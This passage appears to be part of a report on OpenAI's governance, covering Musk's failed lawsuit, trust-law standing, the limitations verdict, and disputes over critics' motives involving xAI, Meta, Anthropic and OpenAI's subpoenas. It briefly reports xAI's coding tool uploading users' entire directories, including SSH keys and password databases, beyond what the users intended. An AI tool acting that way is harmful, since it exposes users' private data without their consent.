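In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed" compliant on eight. It marked three as "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, support for the nonprofit, and the independence of the board. It called one partly met and one uncertain, and two weren't yet due. So these persistent critics of OpenAI found no definite breach in the first ten months, but they could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments, because the evidence on most of the rest is private.

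*OpenAI Report Card* is harsher and less careful. It says the agreement requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly, but the agreement only requires the PBC to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs. It also says OpenAI dropped safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring, but only the wording on the nonprofit's tax form changed, not its legally binding mission. Its verdict on governance, that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent", is fair as far as the boards are concerned.

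OpenAI's replies mostly concern safety rather than control. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that California's lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. On control, OpenAI emphasises in its description of its structure that the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them "at any time". That is accurate, but critics complain that most of the people who hold this power are also directors of the company.

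On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced a more substantial response. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that staff from four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. They could find problems like the ones OpenAI's staff dismissed in June, and perhaps supply some of the expertise that the SSC seems to lack. But their task is to examine the company's technical work, not whether the Foundation's directors are supervising it.

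## Can a court enforce a founding promise?

Elon Musk sued twice in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's founding promises, which California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident doesn't try to do. His second case went to trial in the spring of 2026. He lost because he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had made him a binding promise or broken one. But the judge did rule before the trial that a donor could bring such a case, which OpenAI had disputed.

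### What a plaintiff has to prove

A contract needs an agreement between particular parties, terms definite enough for a court to apply, and something given in exchange. A mission statement usually has none of these. OpenAI addressed its 2015 announcement and its Charter to the public, and phrases like "will seek to" give a judge little to enforce. A court can infer a contract from what people wrote and did, but the plaintiff still has to show what each side agreed to.

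A person can create a charitable trust without a bargain by giving property for a particular charitable purpose. The recipient must then use it for that purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's second case, set out the test in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). She relied on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law. It says that a gift to a charity for its general purposes creates no trust, but a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" can, even though the hospital would do research anyway.

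Musk also sued for unjust enrichment and fraud. An unjust enrichment claim lets a plaintiff recover a benefit that the defendant cannot fairly keep. A broken promise counts as fraud only if the person who made it never meant to keep it.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Time limit in California | What became of it in Musk's federal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied contract | An agreement shown by conduct, and a breach | 2 years | Musk dropped it in October 2025 |
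| Charitable trust | An intention to create a trust, specific property, a charitable purpose, and a breach | 3 years | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendant received a benefit at the plaintiff's expense and unjustly kept it | 2 years, in the form Musk used | Too late |
| Fraud | A knowingly false statement meant to be relied on, reasonable reliance, and a loss | 3 years from discovery | Musk dropped it in April 2026 |

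### Can a donor sue?

OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue over a charitable trust, whatever its terms. The objection was serious because the law traditionally left such cases to attorneys general, and the 1959 edition of the Restatement specifically excluded donors.

Gonzalez Rogers traced how California had moved away from that rule. In *Holt* (1964), the state's Supreme Court let people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charity sue alongside the attorney general. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), an appeal court let a donor sue over a professorship it had funded with conditions attached. If UCLA didn't meet them, the professorship was to move to another medical school. The 2012 edition of the Restatement then listed donors among those who may sue. The judge concluded that Musk could sue both as a donor and because he had a special interest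 in how OpenAI used his money.

OpenAI also pointed out that it was a Delaware corporation, and Delaware typically doesn't let donors sue. The judge applied California law anyway, because OpenAI had operated, built up its charitable assets, and allegedly broken its duties in California. The ruling could matter to other AI charities, many of which have their offices in the state.

OpenAI's last objection was that Musk had given most of his money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by firms such as Fidelity. A donor gives up ownership of the money, takes an immediate tax deduction, and later recommends which charities should receive it. OpenAI said this had ended Musk's legal connection to the gifts. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because the funds had followed Musk's recommendations and she thought a contrary rule would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

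The ruling is good for donors, but it is one federal trial judge's reading of state law. Other courts don't have to follow it, and OpenAI could challenge it if the case reaches an appeals court.

### From a founding agreement to a charitable trust

Musk first sued in San Francisco's state court in February 2024. He argued that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "founding agreement" to run OpenAI as a nonprofit and keep its technology open. There was no signed document of that name, so he based this claim on emails and the certificate of incorporation. He also argued that GPT-4 was already AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence, and that OpenAI had in effect made it Microsoft's property by keeping its design secret. OpenAI replied that no founding agreement existed.

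The GPT-4 argument was weak because GPT-4 clearly did not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. The openness argument had to overcome the phrase "when applicable" in the certificate and Musk's reply of "Yup" to Sutskever's 2016 email. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

On 5 August Musk sued again, in federal court. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) led with fraud and added racketeering. By November, *First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) had expanded the case to 26 claims and made Microsoft a defendant. Musk's co-plaintiff, Shivon Zilis, was a former OpenAI director who worked for him.

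Most of those claims never reached a jury. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, but offered an early trial. She found some of the early emails highly suggestive but called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. That August she dismissed three claims for good, including two for racketeering, and allowed OpenAI to countersue, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

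In October 2025 the judge made Musk choose among his overlapping claims, and he dropped implied contract and kept unjust enrichment. So no court ruled on whether the "founding agreement" was a contract. OpenAI (2025) then asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing, that there was no trust to enforce, and that he had sued too late.

Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion in January 2026. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI said he had given the money for its general purposes. The judge found enough evidence on each side to need a trial. At that stage a judge has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, so her decision was not a ruling that Musk was right.

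### The former employees' brief

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief about how the company had used its founding commitments, including the Charter, internally. Chan Loui says they told the court that OpenAI had committed to its purpose in order to attract and keep the best AI researchers.

Their account helps show that people made decisions because of the Charter. If a researcher turned down a better-paid job because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, they gave up money, much as a donor does.

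But the former employees weren't parties to the case, and it's not obvious what they could have sued over. They had signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their own financial interests, but those agreements protected OpenAI, and it would be hard for staff to use them to enforce the Charter.

### What the documents showed about nonprofit status

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk had dropped his fraud claims two days earlier, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He still alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and claimed that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust.

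Musk's lawyers started with messages from 2015. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes texts in which Altman asked for $30 million over five years and Musk replied that governance was "critical", because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman told him he was planning a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. These messages show that Musk cared about the structure and that Altman knew it, but not clearly that Musk made his funding conditional on it, because he didn't say what would happen to his money if the structure changed.

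Musk's email of 20 September 2017 comes closer. During an argument over control and funding, he told his co-founders either to leave or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would give no more money until they had committed to stay, because otherwise he was "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Zilis.

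This looks much more like a gift with conditions, but it came after Musk had made most of his donations. He left the board in February 2018 and then gave just under $10 million more, to pay OpenAI's rent. If the conditions date from September 2017, they cover about a quarter of the money he gave.

OpenAI's best answer was that Musk himself hadn't insisted on a nonprofit. Its lawyers argued that he had pushed for a for-profit company in 2017 provided he controlled it, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports. He also suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", though he still wanted it to remain a "philanthropic endeavor". Altman and Brockman testified that he stopped funding OpenAI when they refused to give him control. A trust's purpose doesn't change because the donor later considers changing it. But if Musk was willing to give up nonprofit status in return for control,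 it's harder to believe that this status was an essential term of his gifts.

### What they showed about openness

Musk testified that he had helped found OpenAI as a "counterpoint" to Google's profit-driven, closed DeepMind. But openness was still the weaker of his two alleged conditions because of the certificate's qualifications and the 2016 email.

Some of the best evidence for Musk on openness came from Microsoft. In March 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, read about OpenAI's commercial plans and wondered in an email whether the big donors knew. He couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no reason to take Musk's side, so his email is useful evidence of how an informed outsider understood the original promise. It can't show what Musk and Altman agreed, because he wasn't part of those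 conversations.

The court papers also revealed that OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft a one-year exclusive licence to commercialise one model, which OpenAI could not open-source during that year. OpenAI therefore agreed to at least some secrecy in exchange for investment, which is stronger evidence of a commercial motive than anything it said publicly at the time.

### Brockman's journal

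The most talked-about exhibit was a private journal that Greg Brockman kept in 2017. That September he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

On 6 November, after Brockman and Altman had reassured Musk about the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that they really wanted a "b-corp" (benefit corporation). He added, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight in which Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him", and wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

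Gonzalez Rogers wrote that a reader could take these notes to show an intention to deceive. More charitably, Brockman could have been reminding himself not to make a promise he might break. But he had already given Musk assurances, and in January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. That was softer than a commitment, and OpenAI didn't create its for-profit arm until March 2019, sixteen months after the entry. The journal is good evidence that Brockman misled Musk about what he wanted, but weaker evidence of a settled plan.

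The journal was also less useful in law than the headlines implied. Brockman's private intentions would be central to a fraud claim, but Musk had dropped his. For a charitable trust, the donor's intention matters most. Brockman also worried about stealing the nonprofit "from him", meaning Musk, but a charity exists to serve its purpose and no founder owns it. By the time of the trial, the entries were mainly relevant to Brockman's credibility with jurors.

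Credibility took up much of the trial. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, spent hours on Altman's 2023 dismissal and told jurors that if they didn't believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win". OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, replied that no document and no other witness backed up Musk (*Bloomberg's Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document" had emerged. Eddy overstated her case, since the September 2017 emails support part of Musk's account, but nobody produced a gift agreement containing his conditions.

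The two sides also disagreed about what had happened to the charity. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. The defence pointed to the size of the nonprofit's stake in the company. A large stake is a good reply to the accusation that someone took the charity's money, but it doesn't help the defence if the donor required OpenAI's work to stay inside the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers had found that OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" its intellectual property to the for-profit company.

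Jurors heard little about whether OpenAI had kept its promises on safety. Law360 reports that the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety and wouldn't let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a trial over AI damaging humanity might happen one day, but "that is not this trial".

### Why the claims were too late

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, so the decision was up to Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims at once, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

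Each of Musk's claims had its own cut-off date, according to The American Bazaar, and a claim was late if he knew or should have known the relevant facts before that date. For the trust claim, the date was 5 August 2021, three years before he sued in federal court. For unjust enrichment, it was 5 August 2022. The third date, 14 November 2021, was three years before he added Microsoft to the case.

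| Date | What Musk knew or did |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Begins to suspect that he is "being swindled", as he later testifies |
| August 2018 | Receives draft terms for OpenAI's for-profit arm from Altman, and doesn't reply |
| March 2019 | Receives the draft announcement, and asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in the company |
| July 2019 | Microsoft's $1 billion investment becomes public |
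| September 2020 | Makes his last payment; writes in public that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| 5 August 2021 | Cut-off date for the trust claim |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion; Musk says he learned the full truth that year |

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden how far it had gone. This argument has some merit for 2019. Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit", but there was no evidence that Altman told him about either the profit cap, which was "north of $250 billion", or the transfer of OpenAI's staff and technology out of the nonprofit. Musk's lawyers also argued that the 2023 deal changed the structure again. Microsoft could receive up to $60 billion on its new investment, and that ceiling was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling roughly every four years.

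His answer is much weaker for September 2020, when he wrote publicly that Microsoft had captured a charity he had funded. That gave him good reason to investigate, and he had nearly four years to do so before he sued in federal court. Withdrawing the state suit probably didn't lose him the case either, because counting back three years from its filing in February 2024 reaches only early 2021, after he had made that statement.

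### What nobody decided

The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They therefore didn't decide:

- whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, and if so whether its terms included openness or nonprofit status;
- whether Altman, Brockman or OpenAI broke those terms, or unjustly enriched themselves;
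- whether Microsoft knowingly helped;
- whether Musk's own conduct should have cost him the case. OpenAI had argued that he had "unclean hands" because he tried to hire away its employees for a rival AI business.

Both sides have claimed more than this. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" and said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts". The verdict did require a factual finding about what Musk knew and when, but the jurors made no finding about the rest of Musk's story, or about Savitt's accusation that Musk had been saving up his claims to use against a competitor. Musk wrote that "the only question is WHEN" Altman and Brockman stole a charity, but the finding that his claims were late doesn't imply that they were otherwise good.

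### How much money was at stake

Press reports and the parties have given different figures for Musk's donations. Gonzalez Rogers put them at about $38 million and treated the figure as undisputed. That total includes $12.7 million for office space between September 2016 and September 2020. It is consistent with OpenAI's earlier statement that it had raised "less than $45 million" from him.

Musk sought up to about 3,500 times what he had donated. His January 2026 court filing gave a range of roughly $79 billion to $134 billion, covering gains by both OpenAI and Microsoft. His expert witness, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed up to $134 billion of value to the donations and supported that figure in court, although Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, uses a higher one. The money would have gone to charity rather than to Musk.

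Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026) reported in April that Musk also wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. These requests had more to do with the founding promises than the money did. But a court would have hesitated to undo the restructuring even if Musk had won, especially as OpenAI was worth around $852 billion by May 2026. The judge never had to decide whether to do so, because Musk lost. Wazzan had been testifying about remedies for an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce the verdict.

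### The appeal

Musk announced within a day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on an appeal had appeared by early December 2026, and the dismissal still stood.

Part of the case may also be unfinished. The judge had left Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for a second phase, and Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, reported that both sides turned to that phase after the verdict. In federal court, a party usually cannot appeal until the judge has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them.

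Musk's prospects on appeal look poor. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers has pointed out that when Musk should have known about the alleged breach was a question of fact. He would have a better chance if he could show a legal error, such as a wrong rule about when the limitations period starts for a breach that happens in stages. Even then, he would probably win a new trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI broke its promises.

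### Founding documents as evidence

The founding texts were most useful in court as evidence of what people intended. The certificate showed that the founders had set up a charity and hoped to open-source its work. Musk needed private emails to show that he had given money on those terms, because the certificate was OpenAI's statement about itself and applied equally to every donor.

The Charter helped Musk even less. OpenAI published it in April 2018, after he had left the board and stopped his quarterly donations, so only some of his rent payments could have depended on it. Its promises about safety and stop-and-assist may be OpenAI's most important, but they didn't fit a lawsuit about gifts from 2016 and 2017.

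The donor in the UCLA case had a much stronger position, because the gift came with conditions and a consequence for breaking them. A donor to an AI charity could set similar terms by naming the events that count as a breach, such as moving staff into a company with outside investors, and requiring the charity to report them. The reporting duty might matter most, because prompt reports of each change would make it harder for the charity to mislead the donor and for the donor to claim ignorance later.

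Few early donors will negotiate like this with friends who are starting a charity. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* treats the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit norms. Even so, the lawsuit made public Brockman's journal, the terms of Microsoft's contracts and sworn testimony about the safety committee, none of which OpenAI had volunteered.

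California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, while Musk, as a donor, had three. If that period began when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, Bonta could sue over the transfer of the nonprofit's staff and technology until March 2029, although his agreement not to oppose the restructuring would make the case awkward to bring.

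## Are the critics business rivals, and does it matter?

After Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Schrager's *Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers made a similar claim about other critics in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), telling California that many of the company's most powerful detractors "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters".

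Musk and Meta do compete with OpenAI. But the lawyers were answering a petition from charities, foundations and labour leaders, whose arguments they said "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Musk's rivalry with OpenAI is a good reason to distrust his account of what the founders agreed, but it does little to discredit the charities and doesn't change what OpenAI's certificate of incorporation says.

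### What Musk wanted in 2017

The best evidence for OpenAI's argument is Musk's correspondence, much of which OpenAI (2024) published while he was suing it. In November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's launch, he wrote that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp" (an ordinary American company) "with a parallel nonprofit". In August 2017, an OpenAI system beat the world's best players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches. Musk told his co-founders that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, and they spent the following six weeks negotiating terms for a for-profit company.

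Shivon Zilis, a go-between, reported that Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the proposed company. He also wanted to be chief executive. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the proposed terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and he ended the talks that afternoon. In December 2018, after he had left the board, he told them that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

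Musk was willing to turn OpenAI into a company when he expected to run it, and he agreed that donations would never be enough. When Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring in March 2025, she also saw evidence that he had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company himself, Law360 reports. His later complaint looks more like an objection to who ended up in charge than a defence of nonprofits.

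### Musk as a competitor

Musk started xAI, which makes the Grok models, in March 2023. The same month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked all labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. He first sued OpenAI the following February.

In February 2025 Musk led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman answered "No thank you" and offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of that price. OpenAI's lawyers later called Musk's offer "a sham bid by a financially motivated competitor". They cited an Axios report that Musk would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. That condition suggests that buying OpenAI wasn't his main aim.

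Even if Musk's bid was a sham, it raised a fair question about how much the charity should receive. OpenAI was then planning to end the nonprofit's control, and the bid put a public price on what the charity would be giving up. Directors who accepted much less would have had to explain why. A high price helped Musk by making the restructuring harder, but it also helped the charity.

Musk's companies have also sued OpenAI over other matters. X Corp. and xAI brought an antitrust case in Texas against Apple and OpenAI over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. In February, OpenAI (2026) asked the judge to make X Corp. and xAI hand over evidence. A separate xAI suit accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through engineers it hired. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that a judge permanently dismissed that suit in June because xAI hadn't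 shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to take anything.

Neither case concerns OpenAI's mission, so both support the company's view that Musk is fighting it wherever he can. OpenAI has fought back in the same way, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2026 to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

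### xAI's own record

Musk has been free at xAI to adopt the safeguards he says OpenAI abandoned. The company began as a Nevada benefit corporation, promising "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that this status required a yearly outside assessment and a public report.

xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk's first lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit status was still before a California court. Hardly anyone noticed. A year later both Fortune (2025) and OpenAI's own lawyers were still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation.

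xAI's record on openness is better but patchy. It published the weights of Grok 1 in 2024 and of Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Musk called Grok 2.5 the company's "best model last year", Jiang reports in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, and said Grok 3 would follow within six months. Grok 2.5's licence limits commercial models derived from the model, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*.

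In February 2026, when the release of Grok 3's weights was due, Musk repeated his promise to publish them (TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026)). They apparently still hadn't appeared by mid-2026, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion. So xAI, like OpenAI, keeps its best models closed. But it has published the weights of two former flagships, while OpenAI has apparently never released those of GPT-3 or GPT-4.

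xAI's record on safety and transparency gives Musk little standing to criticise anyone. Earlier versions of Grok produced hateful and conspiratorial answers, and xAI tied for last place in the 2025 transparency index, well below OpenAI. In July 2026 users found that xAI's coding tool could upload the whole directory they ran it in. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes one user who reported that it had uploaded "my SSH keys, my password manager database, my documents, photos, videos, everything". xAI disabled the feature and published the tool's code, and Musk promised to delete the data.

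All of this weakens Musk's testimony that nonprofit status and openness were essential to him, but it doesn't help OpenAI show that it kept its promises, since both companies could have broken theirs.

### Meta's letter to California

Meta wrote to Attorney General Bonta on 12 December 2024, asking him to stop OpenAI's conversion. It accused OpenAI of "taking and reappropriating assets it built as a charity" and predicted more start-ups that would be "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable", according to Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI's for-profit conversion too*. Meta also supported Musk and Zilis as representatives of the public in court.

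Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion in 2025, largely on AI, and would have gained if a rival couldn't offer investors ordinary shares. That gave it an obvious commercial interest, but its arguments still have to be checked one by one.

CalMatters (2025) reports that Meta warned the conversion would let start-ups enjoy a nonprofit's tax status until they began making money. This seems a weak description of OpenAI, whose billions came from investors expecting a return, not from donors. Meta's argument about charitable assets is much stronger. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, replied that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake". He thereby accepted that the charity was owed something, but left open how much. Many people with no competing business raised the same question.

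### The accusation against Anthropic

Supporters of open models have accused Anthropic of a different kind of self-interest, regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The dispute grew out of SB 53, a September 2025 California law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety policies and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic had endorsed the law. That October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear.

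Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in November, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. He called studies like this dubious and said the people behind them wanted to regulate open models out of existence.

Dario Amodei replied to Sacks that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard to separate state laws.

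This is a good answer for SB 53. The law's requirements depend on a developer's computing power and revenue, not on whether it publishes its weights, and Anthropic is one of the few companies that must obey all of them. The answer is less complete for other policies. Anthropic also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from. A company would support those restrictions if it were worried about either national security or cheap competitors.

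Sacks and LeCun had interests of their own, since Sacks invested in technology start-ups and LeCun's employer published model weights. But researchers can test whether the danger is real without settling who was sincere. AISI and Epoch AI, neither of which sells models, found in 2026 that open-weight models could carry out serious hacking tasks only months after closed ones. LeCun's dismissal of the danger looks much weaker after those tests, although they don't show that any particular rule is good.

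### OpenAI's demands to nonprofits

OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit in 2025 to find out whether competitors were behind its nonprofit critics. It sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven groups, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees. It had campaigned for SB 53 and filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at his home.

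OpenAI had some reason to ask who funded the groups. It had countersued Musk for harassment, so proof that he was paying groups to attack it would have been relevant. Musk had also reportedly tried to involve Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in his bid to buy OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, as saying the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors.

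But OpenAI asked for much more than that. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, published the demands to Encode, and thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post sharply critical of the company, reproduces all nine. Six concerned links to Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute, or attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three sought:

- the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates;
- everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance and any change to it;
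- everything Encode had about SB 53, which legislators were still debating.

The Midas Project, a small watchdog, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, each received a 15-page subpoena, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Johnston said complying would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

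Kwon defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation, saying that lawyers usually start with broad wording and then negotiate. He also said that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his view that Encode had made itself part of the case by siding with Musk.

Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee and a litigator by training, disagreed. He pointed out that Encode's brief already included information about its funding. Three of the other groups, the Midas Project, Eko and LASST, hadn't filed a brief in Musk's case, but they and Encode had all campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of them on the Not For Private Gain letter, so he wasn't neutral, but anyone can check the court file to see who submitted a brief.

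OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any evidence that Musk or Meta funded or directed these groups. Calvin said the Musk documents OpenAI wanted from Encode didn't exist. Kwon acknowledged that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused other requests, and that the time for gathering evidence was over. OpenAI therefore never got a full answer, and the lack of evidence doesn't rule out every link.

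The lead that attracted the most attention turned up no connection between Musk and CANI, another critical group. OpenAI had suspected one because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

The groups also pointed to their record of criticising Musk. One had said he ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI "saintly in comparison", according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which led the petition to Bonta and later received a subpoena, said her foundation cared about the case because OpenAI had built up its assets for a charitable purpose. Johnston said insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena.

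The most telling criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI mustn't become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He thought he might be risking his career by saying so, so it is hard to attribute his view to self-interest.

OpenAI also objected when critics used this kind of argument against its own staff. The charities' petition suggested that employees supported Altman in November 2023 to protect their shares. OpenAI's lawyers called this an "outrageous claim" and saw "no reason to question the integrity" of those employees. But the employees did have a great deal of money at stake, and if that doesn't discredit them, a suspected but unproven link to Musk shouldn't discredit a charity.

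### What a motive can tell us

An accusation is good evidence if the accuser probably wouldn't have made it had it been false. Suppose there is a 50% chance that OpenAI broke some promise. A critic with nothing to gain might accuse it 60% of the time if it had, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. The accusation then raises the probability of a breach from 50% to about 86%, which is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1).

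In a hypothetical case, a rival might make the accusation 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing it from the rival would then raise the probability that it's true from 50% to only 54%. This is why Musk's accusation, without other support, is only weak evidence of guilt, though the fact that he is a competitor doesn't make it evidence of innocence.

A document's contents don't depend on who quotes it. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation rules out private gain whether Musk, Meta or a law professor points it out.

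However, an interested party can choose which documents to quote and where to end the quotation. Musk's lawyers told the court that in 2017 he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. The longer extract from the call notes, printed in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), changes the meaning a good deal, because it shows him asking how to "transition from non-profit to something" that was both philanthropic and a "B-corp or C-corp".

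OpenAI has done this too. Its 2024 timeline quotes Musk's email as saying he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" and leaves out the next words, "but this will change quickly". Musk went on to describe a board of about 16 on which he would have 25% of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman feared he would keep control anyway, and they may have been right, but the shortened quotation makes his proposal look more extreme than it was. To its credit, OpenAI printed the whole email further down the page. It also printed the two men's admission that they had let the idea of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" influence their decisions.

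Brockman's journal needs the same careful reading. In it, he wrote that he and Sutskever couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit. OpenAI's longer extract shows that he then drafted a more candid statement, saying that they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". This supports OpenAI's explanation that he was trying to avoid a lie. But the same extract includes "the true answer is that we want him out", which strongly helps Musk's case.

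Motive also affects which remedy a critic asks for. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring, while Meta wanted California to block the restructuring. Either remedy would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, without imposing anything on xAI or Meta. A regulator can accept a rival's complaint but reject its remedy, as Bonta and Jennings roughly did when they let OpenAI issue ordinary shares but kept the nonprofit in control.

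Courts can hear a critic's claim even if the critic is a business rival. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's charitable trust claim against OpenAI go to trial although he ran a competitor. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes OpenAI as calling the case part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment". OpenAI could still use Musk's conduct as a defence, but that conduct didn't prevent him from presenting documents.

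### What the critics have at stake

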